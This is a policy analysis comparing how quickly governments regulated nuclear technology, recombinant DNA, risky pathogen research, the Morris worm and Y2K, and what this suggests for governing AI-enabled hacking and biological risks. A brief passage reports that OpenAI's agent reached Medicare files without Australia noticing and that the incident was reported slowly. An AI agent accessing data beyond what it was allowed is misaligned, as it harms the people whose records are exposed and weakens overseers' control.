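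People disagree about which experiments the rules cover. In one project that NIH funded from 2014, researchers at the Wuhan Institute of Virology put spike proteins from eight coronaviruses into another bat coronavirus. The altered virus could infect human cells. Some critics said the pause should have covered this work, while others replied that the original virus could already infect human cells, so nothing had become more transmissible. NIH reportedly sided with the second group. That dispute is separate from the unresolved question of where COVID-19 came from.

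The benefits are also disputed. GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026) found broad agreement that the work can be dangerous, but no agreement on how much it had directly led to vaccines or treatments. In 2023 GAO urged HHS to adopt standard terms for deciding which proposals need extra review, but HHS had not done so by December 2025.

Officials can keep starting over because the rules are not based on a single law. The United States has no overarching federal law on laboratory safety and security with enforceable penalties, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025). Executive Order 14292, which also reopened the DNA screening rules, gave officials 120 days to revise or replace the 2024 policy, but they took 441 days.

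The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) lists seven dangerous outcomes, such as making a pathogen spread more easily or resist treatment. An experiment with a "substantial risk" of one of them, and of serious harm to society, gets no federal money. An experiment that "could potentially" have such results may go ahead if an independent body finds that it falls outside the banned group. Older policies relied partly on lists of pathogens, which can miss newly created organisms. The new policy avoids this weakness but requires scientists to distinguish a substantial risk from a merely possible one.

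SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some people who want tighter rules fear the policy's vague wording will cause confusion. The American Society for Microbiology warns that the policy could stop research needed against future outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. How serious these problems become depends on agencies' guidance for laboratories, which was due in mid-November.

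In June 2025, NIH suspended funding for these projects until agencies issue guidance and set up the review body. The suspension has served as a safeguard during the delay, but it may also hold up useful work for 19 months or more. The policy doesn't cover computer-only research unless it involves a foreign country, institution or person of concern. A researcher can therefore use federal money to design a new virus with AI, but needs approval before making one that could be dangerous.

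### The Morris worm: a response centre in five weeks

On 2 November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a student at Cornell University, released a worm, a program that copied itself from one computer to another. It exploited software flaws and easily guessed passwords. It copied itself far more often than he intended, and the copies slowed many machines to a halt. GAO's *Computer Security* (1989) estimated that it infected up to 6,000 computers within hours. University experts removed the worm from most sites within two days, and it did no permanent damage, though a few changes could have made it far more destructive.

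Officials and researchers held a post-mortem meeting within a week. On 6 December the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, announced a Computer Emergency Response Team at Carnegie Mellon University. APRICOT's *The Beginning of the CERT Coordination Center* says the team was meant to be a focal point for internet users' security concerns. The centre also wrote the guide that agencies now use to apply CISA's patching deadlines.

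DARPA could move fast because the team was small and inexpensive, and the agency needed no new law to create it. The team could collect reports and send warnings, but it could not make anyone fix a computer. In July 1989, GAO (1989) still listed the lack of a security focal point among the internet's weaknesses, so creating the team had not settled who was in charge of security. GAO also noted that federal computer-crime laws did not specifically address viruses. Prosecutors instead used a 1986 law against computer fraud, and a jury convicted Morris in January 1990.

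Rules for the owners of vulnerable computers came much later. In May 2015 the Department of Homeland Security gave civilian agencies 30 days to fix critical flaws in systems connected to the internet. Agencies already had security duties, but this was their first general deadline for patching such flaws.

### Y2K: the deadline nobody could move

The Y2K problem shows how governments behave when they face a fixed deadline, although it was a programming flaw rather than a dual-use technology. Programmers had long saved memory by storing years as two digits. On 1 January 2000, a program might read "00" as 1900 and calculate that someone born in 1960 was minus 60 years old. Banks, power companies and hospitals used such programs.

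Specialists had known about the Year 2000 computer flaw for decades. Peter de Jager, a Canadian consultant, brought it to wider attention with an article in *Computerworld* in September 1993. A subcommittee of the US House of Representatives held a first hearing in April 1996, and in February 1998 President Clinton ordered agencies to protect their critical programmes and created a council to oversee the work. The White House set March 1999 as the target for repairing critical federal systems, which left nine months for tests and late repairs. In October 1998, Congress passed a law that protected companies from some lawsuits when they shared information about their repairs, much as the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 does for companies that share information about cyber threats.

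The US federal government spent about $8.5 billion on the Year 2000 computer problem. Very little went wrong in January 2000, and people have argued since about whether the repairs prevented a disaster. Sceptics point to Italy, Russia and South Korea, which spent proportionally much less and also had few serious failures. The Australian economist John Quiggin argued in 2005 that organisations could have left many minor systems alone and repaired any that failed.

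Defenders reply that some of those countries depended less on computers, and that late starters could use fixes others had already paid for. The second argument is stronger, because a software maker that repaired its product for American customers could send the same repair to Italy. It may also explain why many small American businesses did nothing and had little trouble. But there were real failures, including a hospital computer in Sheffield, England, that miscalculated mothers' ages and gave 154 pregnant women wrong estimates of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome.

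To judge whether the spending was worthwhile, researchers would need to compare organisations that made repairs with similar organisations, running similar software, that did not. Comparing countries cannot settle the question because they differed in many ways besides spending. Spending on power grids and payment systems was probably worthwhile as insurance, but the case for checking every office computer is weaker.

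### The intervals side by side

The table measures each interval from the first demonstration or, for Y2K, from the first prominent warning. It counts conditions on public money as binding rules.

| | Starting date | First official response | First binding rule | First international rule | What forced the pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear technology | December 1938 | 10 months | 7 years 7 months | 18 years 7 months (IAEA), 31 years (treaty) | War, then fear of the bomb spreading |
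| Recombinant DNA | June 1973 | 16 months | 3 years | 30 years | Scientists' own concern |
| Enhanced pathogens | September 2011 | 3 months | 3 years 1 month | None after 15 years | Publicity, laboratory accidents, COVID-19 |
| Morris worm | November 1988 | 5 weeks | 26½ years | 15 years 8 months | A failure that everyone could see |
| Y2K | September 1993 | 2 years 7 months | 4 years 5 months | None | A fixed date |

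The Cartagena Protocol, the international agreement that covers recombinant DNA, has governed trade in living modified organisms since 2003. The Convention on Cybercrime, which covers computer worms, has been in force since 2004. It deals with criminal offences and does not require anyone to patch computers.

Some entries depend heavily on the choice of date. If the count starts at the first bomb test in July 1945, the American law took one year, the IAEA 12 and the treaty almost 25. If the 2012 policy on risky research counts as binding, the figure for enhanced pathogens falls from about three years to six months. The interval for the worm ends at the 2015 patching deadline, which is treated as the binding rule, and would be shorter if an earlier, vaguer security duty counted instead.

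In every case, officials responded long before they adopted binding rules, and international rules took more than 15 years if they came at all. The cases show no steady slowdown from oldest to newest, which the pacing problem would predict, though five cases are too few to rule one out. The 22-year gap between the synthetic poliovirus and the first US funding condition on DNA screening seems long compared with the other cases. CISA issued its new patching directive only 64 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, faster than any first binding rule in the table. But CISA was tightening rules it already had, which is easier than writing the first one.

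### How well do the comparisons fit AI?

In 1945 only one government had the atomic bomb, and in 1974 only a limited number of laboratories could splice genes. Frontier AI models are similar today in that only a few companies build them, so a government can still meet with all of those companies at once, as the White House did in September 2026. This similarity ends when someone publishes an open-weight model of comparable ability, because anyone with a suitable computer would then also need to cooperate.

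Nuclear inspectors track scarce material, which has no close equivalent in AI. Training a frontier model takes many advanced chips, which officials can count and restrict from export. Running a finished model takes far fewer, and software that attacks a network needs no special material. Biology is closer to the nuclear case because an attacker has to obtain physical DNA or a live pathogen. But laboratories worldwide use DNA for harmless work, and microbes multiply, so nobody can account for either the way inspectors account for plutonium.

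The Atomic Energy Act is a poor guide to how quickly governments can adapt to AI, because in 1946 Congress was reorganising factories the government already owned. Private companies own today's leading AI models and can lobby or go to court. The 1976 guidelines are a better comparison, but they worked well for scientists who needed public money. A similar rule would have little influence on an AI company that raises billions from investors.

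Of these earlier technologies, the Morris worm is the most like AI in how fast copies spread. It reached thousands of machines before most of their owners knew it existed, and a leaked model can spread just as quickly. But people could tell something was wrong because the worm slowed their computers down. OpenAI's agent reached the Medicare files without Australia noticing, and a stolen password can go unnoticed for months. When harm is hard to see, officials may never get the kind of shock that led to a response centre within five weeks of the worm.

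The worm and Y2K are the most useful comparisons for AI-enabled hacking, because in both cases safety depended on thousands of organisations repairing their own systems. Recombinant DNA and enhanced pathogens are closer to the biological threat, since both required rules for research that might also bring large benefits. Nuclear control is the least similar of the five cases, even though people often propose an IAEA for AI.

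### The cases that did not become famous

These cases are well known partly because something dramatic happened, such as a bomb, a celebrated conference or a countdown to midnight. Fewer historians study technologies that governments regulated quietly and on time, or scares that faded before anyone wrote a rule. A list of famous cases may therefore make governments look more dependent on shocks than they are.

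The sample is also biased towards good outcomes. No nuclear war followed the slow treaty, and nobody has shown that recombinant DNA caused an outbreak. The world may have been lucky, so these cases don't show that a delay of decades is safe. Most of the evidence is American, so it is a weak guide to how a smaller country, or one without elections, would have acted.

The United States had controls on encryption early, but they did not stop the technology from spreading. It already treated strong encryption as a weapon that needed an export licence when the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP in 1991. PGP was a free program for scrambling email so that only the recipient could read it, and copies soon spread abroad. The federal government investigated Zimmermann for about three years and closed the case in 1996 without charging him. By 2000 it had dropped most of the controls,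 since people everywhere could already download the software.

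## What slows public institutions, and what speeds them up?

In March 2022 the United States passed a law requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyberattacks within 72 hours. The requirement was still not in force in late November 2026. Consultation, a change of administration, a government shutdown and disputes over which companies to cover had all delayed it. Governments have moved much faster when officials already had the legal powers, money and staff they needed, though some of their fast measures went wrong.

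### Hiring and pay

A government that wants an AI security specialist has to advertise the job, compare applicants under civil service rules and often wait for a security clearance. Pay is another obstacle. The main US federal pay scale stops just short of $200,000 a year, while AI companies pay experienced researchers several times as much.

In December 2014, Congress tried to speed up hiring by letting the Department of Homeland Security set its own pay and hiring rules for cyber specialists. The department spent almost seven years designing the new system and writing regulations for it, and launched it in November 2021. It could then pay some specialists as much as the vice president earned.

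Britain's AISI has offered its most senior technical staff about £145,000 a year, with more than half of that paid as an allowance on top of the ordinary salary. Within two and a half years of its founding, the institute was running the tests that showed what Mythos Preview could do. Higher pay probably helped, but AISI also had more money than its American counterpart.

In a MeriTalk survey of 100 federal cybersecurity staff in July and August 2026, 51% named tight budgets or competing priorities as a barrier to stronger defences, 48% named old systems, and 45% named a shortage of specialist skills. Two companies that sell security services paid for the research, which is a reason to be cautious about its finding that staff most want more automation. The companies had less obvious reason to exaggerate the finding that 83% of respondents said organisations understand their cyber risks better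 than they can act on them.

### Getting an AI tool approved

Federal agencies generally need proof that a commercial cloud service is secure before they put government data into it. FedRAMP checks services centrally so that each agency doesn't have to repeat the whole review. Most leading AI models run as cloud services, so they have to go through FedRAMP too.

President Biden's AI order of October 2023 led to a plan for moving generative AI up FedRAMP's queue. Eight months later, after more than 200 public comments, GSA, the agency that houses FedRAMP, announced the final version in *Making access to AI a priority* (2024). GSA took the first applications that summer. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. That August, GSA (2025) announced a new fast track for AI chat services that federal workers would use routinely and that could meet the requirements within two months.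 FedRAMP put OpenAI's ChatGPT Enterprise first on the list and planned to finish by early November, about two years after Biden's order.

FedRAMP's own review was only a small part of those two years. In July 2025, FedRAMP (2025) reported that reviews typically took under five weeks and that it had granted more than 100 approvals in six months. It had also approved the first services through its new automated process, FedRAMP 20x, less than four months after launching it. The five weeks appear to cover only the time in FedRAMP's queue, not a company's own preparation.

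AISI thinks open-weight models take 4 to 7 months to catch up with the frontier in cyber, and five weeks is still 16 to 29% of that time. OpenAI was also seeking approval for ChatGPT Enterprise at the "Low" level, which is for information whose loss would do limited damage. An agency would need more extensive checks before using an AI model on sensitive records. MeriTalk reports that in May 2026 the federal chief information officer, Greg Barbaccia, was still trying to get frontier models through FedRAMP faster. Skipping the checks would be risky, because an AI agent with access to an agency's network is an attractive target for attackers.

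### Four and a half years for one reporting rule

In May 2021 a ransomware attack shut down Colonial Pipeline, which carries much of the fuel used on the US East Coast. Attacks were increasing, and Congress wanted to know more about how many there were and what harm they did. It passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), which became law on 15 March 2022, eight months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The act requires a company to report a serious incident to CISA within 72 hours of reasonably believing it has happened, and a ransom payment within 24 hours of making it.

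Congress let CISA decide which companies and incidents to cover. US agencies usually settle such details through rulemaking. They publish a draft, invite comments, respond to the important ones and send the final version to the White House for review. These steps are slow, but an agency that skips them risks having a court throw out the rule.

| Period | Days | What happened | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
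| 15 March 2022 to 4 April 2024 | 751 | CISA consults and writes a draft | The law allowed two years |
| 4 April to 3 July 2024 | 90 | The public comments | Required procedure, plus an extra 30 days for industry |
| 3 July 2024 to 20 January 2025 | 201 | CISA works through the comments | Hundreds of comments on a complex draft |
| 20 January 2025 to 14 February 2026 | 390 | CISA postpones the final rule to May 2026 | Change of government, disputes over scope |
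| 14 February to 30 April 2026 | 75 | CISA cancels planned meetings | No budget |
| 30 April to 1 October 2026 | 154 | CISA holds the meetings and finishes the rule | Disputes over scope and overlap |

The periods add up to 1,661 days, and the first takes up 45% of them. Congress had built most of this delay into the law. According to CISA's *Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) Reporting Requirements* (2024), the draft was due on 15 March 2024, so CISA published it only 20 days late. Before writing it, CISA held ten public sessions around the country and others for particular industries (Jaikaran, *CIRCIA*, 2024).

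A reasonable request can lengthen a comment period. In *Request for Extension on Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act*, Eggers (2024) asked on behalf of a group of industry organisations for 30 more days to study the draft, one day after it appeared. CISA (2024) agreed to the extension.

The 390 days after President Trump took office are harder to explain. The final rule was due in October 2025, but that August, Bloomberg Government's *Cyber Agency Pushes Data Breach Reporting Final Rule to 2026* (2025) reported a new target of May 2026. CISA said it needed the time to reduce the burden on companies and fit the rule to other agencies' requirements. Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, said the administration had "burned seven months doing nothing". The committee's Republican chair, Andrew Garbarino, supported the delay if CISA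 used it to listen to companies. Lauren Boas Hayes, who used to run the programme, said CISA was always going to struggle to meet the deadline without a confirmed director.

The dates partly support Thompson's complaint. Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem already favoured more consultation in May 2025, according to CyberScoop's *CISA pushes final cyber incident reporting rule to May 2026* (2025). CISA announced its new meetings nine months later, on 13 February 2026, and the department's funding ran out the next day. CISA had planned to finish the meetings on 2 April but held the last one on 18 June, according to its notice in the Federal Register (2026). This 77-day delay was almost exactly as long as the shutdown.

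CISA sent its final cyber incident reporting rule to the White House on 1 October 2026, almost a year after the legal deadline. MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026) reported that the rule was still under review on 11 November. The review can take 90 days, which would end on 30 December. According to Wiley Rein's *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules*, the White House has cleared many rules in a few weeks, and companies can use the review to press for final changes. The rule is expected to take effect in early 2027, nearly five years after Congress passed the law, according to National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026).

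### What the argument was about

The draft covers about 316,000 organisations. Most qualify because of what they do, such as running a hospital. Companies in critical sectors also qualify if they are too big to count as small businesses, and many in industry wanted CISA to drop this size test. Davis Wright Tremaine's *CISA Seeks Additional Feedback on Cybersecurity Reporting Rules* (2026) reports that the test brings in just over 30,000 organisations that would otherwise be exempt, about 10% of the total. But the draft has no other test for dams, food producers, commercial facilities, or oil and gas companies, so deleting the size test would leave them out.

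Companies also complained about overlapping duties. A government study found 52 federal requirements to report cyber incidents, including some that were only proposed, and every state has its own data breach law. The largest industry group in the draft, about 72,000 defence contractors, already reports to the Pentagon, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules* (2026). CIRCIA excuses a company from reporting if it has sent similar information to another agency on a similar timetable and that agency has agreed to share it with CISA. But the draft named no existing requirement that would qualify. A hospital might therefore have to write several reports about one attack while still trying to restore patient records.

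CISA estimated the cost to government and industry at $2.6 billion over 11 years. That averages about $750 a year for each covered organisation, which seems modest, although organisations that are attacked would bear much of it. Two stronger objections are that a flood of minor reports could bury the important ones, and that a central collection of companies' unfixed flaws would be valuable to an attacker who stole it.

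The extra year may not have changed much. Fein, Skeath and Leslie concluded after the June meetings that the requirements were unlikely to change substantially (*CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead*, 2026). But Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, said "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the rule to existing requirements (Federal News Network, *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting*, 2026). Outsiders can't tell who is right until the White House publishes the text.

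Other rules show how much political support matters to speed. ExecutiveGov's *CISA Expects Final CIRCIA Rule in September* (2026) reports that two cybersecurity rules for federal contractors, both proposed in 2023, were still unfinished in July 2026. The health department finalized a proposal to cut requirements for health software in only ten months, at a time when deregulation was a priority for the administration. Even then, officials had to drop more than half of the planned cuts after objections, according to National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* (2026). Ten months is quick for an American rule, but it is longer than AISI's estimate of how soon open-weight models catch up in cyber.

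### When officials disagree about the threat

Uncertainty about the threat can cause delay even when nobody is obstructing action. The Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities by more than 100 contributors, estimates that open-weight models are 3 to 12 months behind the frontier, depending on the capability (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026). If a rule takes ten months from when a capability reaches the frontier, it would come seven months too late with a three-month lag but in time with a 12-month lag, so two sensible officials could read the same estimate and disagree about whether to hurry.

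Waiting for better evidence is also risky, because the evidence can arrive at the same time as the problem. According to the same document, new AI models abruptly raised the number of flaws found in some critical software by over 1,000%. Its priorities include shared reporting of serious AI-enabled cyber incidents. CIRCIA's reports could supply some of that information, so the delay to the CIRCIA rule leaves officials with less evidence for writing other rules.

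### What has made governments faster

Powers that exist before an emergency save the most time. On 13 December 2020, the day the public learned that spies had got into US agencies through SolarWinds software, CISA ordered civilian agencies to disconnect the affected products and report by noon the next day that they had done so. CISA could act within hours because Congress had already given Homeland Security the power to issue emergency directives. The 2026 patching directive was also quick because CISA could order agencies to act without rulemaking.

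Emergency powers can also slow a response. On 4 February 2020 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) used its emergency powers to authorise a COVID-19 test made by the CDC, but many of the kits were faulty. Under the same emergency rules, other laboratories needed permission before using their own tests. The FDA did not relax that requirement until 29 February, and in the meantime the virus spread largely undetected.

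Governments can also agree in advance on a trigger, a measurable event that starts an action without a new debate. In July 2020, a forecast of severe floods in Bangladesh passed a threshold that the United Nations had set, and a UN fund released about $5 million before the floods peaked. The World Bank's pandemic insurance scheme had a much worse trigger, which required, among other things, that 12 weeks pass after an outbreak began, so COVID-19 did not meet its conditions until the end of March 2020. A trigger based on a forecast will sometimes cause a false alarm, but one that requires proof of widespread harm comes too late to prevent much of it.

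The EU's AI Act already presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and it requires the developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks. This trigger is easy to check but only loosely related to danger, since a smaller model can catch up by using more computing power per question. A better trigger, so far only an idea, might shorten patching deadlines automatically once an open-weight model could take over a test network. The American testing framework has thresholds for hacking ability, but they are classified and lead only to voluntary tests.

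Scheduled reviews are milder than expiry dates because the old rule stays in force while officials reconsider it. CISA will review its patching deadlines every year, whereas the DNA screening policy requires a review only every four years. An expiry date puts more pressure on politicians, but the public loses the protection if they are late. The 2015 law on sharing cyber threat information lapsed in October 2025 because Congress did not renew it in time. Congress then extended it "without substantive changes", according to JD Supra's *On the Sixth Day of Data* (2025).

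Funding can also move quickly. Fast Grants, a privately funded programme, began funding COVID-19 research in April 2020 and aimed to decide on applications within 48 hours. Rocky Campione, a former chief information officer at the US Energy Department, has proposed a federal fund that would quickly pay for small trials of AI in cyber defence. MeriTalk quotes Moira Bergin, the House Democratic aide, on a political obstacle to such spending: "It is hard to do a ribbon cutting next to some security licenses."

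AI itself could save time. In a DARPA competition, the finalists' AI systems found 54 of 63 flaws that the organisers had planted and correctly patched 43, at an average cost of about $152 per task. This is good evidence that AI can speed up finding flaws and writing fixes, but weak evidence that governments would patch their own systems much faster, because installing a fix there often takes longest. In MeriTalk's survey, 90% of respondents thought attackers were adopting AI faster than defenders were.

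### Is it better to act early or to wait?

Some people would issue rules early and correct them later, because an imperfect rule can protect people while a better one is being drafted. But governments often fail to make the corrections, as with the voluntary US guidance on DNA screening, and companies that have paid to follow one rule may resist the next.

Advocates of caution worry about writing weak evidence into law. A biology rule based on the 2026 trial with novices, for example, would rest on an inconclusive result from older AI models. Advocates of speed reasonably answer that officials don't have to settle how much AI helps attackers before adopting measures that would be useful regardless, such as faster patching and better disease detection.

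The EU's AI Act has become a test of this argument. The act places extra duties on "high-risk" uses of AI, such as choosing job applicants, assessing loans and controlling safety equipment in power networks. Companies must manage risks, keep records, allow human oversight and protect the systems against attack. Many of these duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, took effect on 27 July and moved them to 2 December 2027. It also gave AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, until 2 August 2028, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

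Supporters of the postponement argued that the technical standards companies needed were not ready and that some countries had not yet chosen their regulators. Companies would have had to guess how to comply, and wrong guesses would have hurt small ones most. Opponents replied that everyone had known the date for two years and that the EU was rewarding its own delay. Companies that had prepared on time gained nothing from the postponement, and job applicants whom an AI system unfairly rejected would wait another 16 months for protection.

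Supporters of the delay have the better case about August 2026, because regulators would have struggled to judge compliance without standards. But opponents are right that the delay will make the next deadline less believable. Under the Commission's original proposal, the duties would have started once the standards were ready, or on a final date at the latest. That could have brought the protection forward if the standards came early.

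The postponement did not delay enforcement of the separate rules for the most capable models, so it is weak evidence of how ready Europe is for AI-enabled hacking or biological weapons. It does affect cyber defence in one respect, because power and water companies will wait longer for the AI systems they buy to meet the new security requirements.

### Should governments rely on the companies?

Lorrie King, of the White House cyber office, said in May 2026 that American companies' abilities and insight "often outpace governments". Companies can also make commitments without years of rulemaking, as six did when they signed the White House accord in September. A voluntary scheme can give officials experience that helps them write a better law later.

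Voluntary schemes depend on companies that can be slow to report their own failures, as OpenAI was with Australia, and some companies may never sign. A developer that publishes an open-weight model from another country has little reason to follow an American accord. An American law would have trouble reaching that developer too, as defenders of voluntary schemes can fairly point out, but it could at least bind the companies that sell their services in the United States. The DNA guidance shows that a voluntary arrangement can last long after officials have learned what they need to know. Congress could set a date by which a voluntary scheme becomes compulsory unless it votes otherwise.

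### Should AI development slow down?

"Pacing the Frontier", an open letter of July 2026, argued for slowing AI development to give institutions time to catch up. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, took up the idea in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to accepting evaluators without waiting for other companies, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would match that commitment.

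The Trump administration objects that slowing AI development would help China. President Trump said in September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", CBS News and the Associated Press reported. A simple calculation supports him, at least on a pause by the leading American companies alone. If they stopped for six months while everyone else carried on, a lead of 4 to 7 months would shrink to one month at most. Defenders would have almost no time to use the strongest models before attackers had something similar. The lead might shrink less if the followers depend on copying the leaders' work.

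If the followers slowed down too, a finished rule would be less out of date. At AISI's estimated doubling time of 4.7 months, the length of hacking task that AI can complete would grow about 4.4-fold during a ten-month rulemaking, but only about 2.1-fold if everyone progressed at half that speed. A shared slowdown is the best reply to the objection about China, and it is why Amodei's proposal includes international cooperation. But it works only if China agrees and each side can check what the other is doing. Outside evaluators would be useful even without such an agreement, because they could warn governments earlier without requiring any company to slow down.

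Supporters of a slowdown also have to show that governments would use the extra time. CISA took nine months to announce more consultation on CIRCIA after the Homeland Security secretary had backed the idea, and nothing about AI required the delay. A slowdown would be easier to defend if governments first named the safeguards they meant to finish, set a deadline for each and provided the staff and money to meet it.
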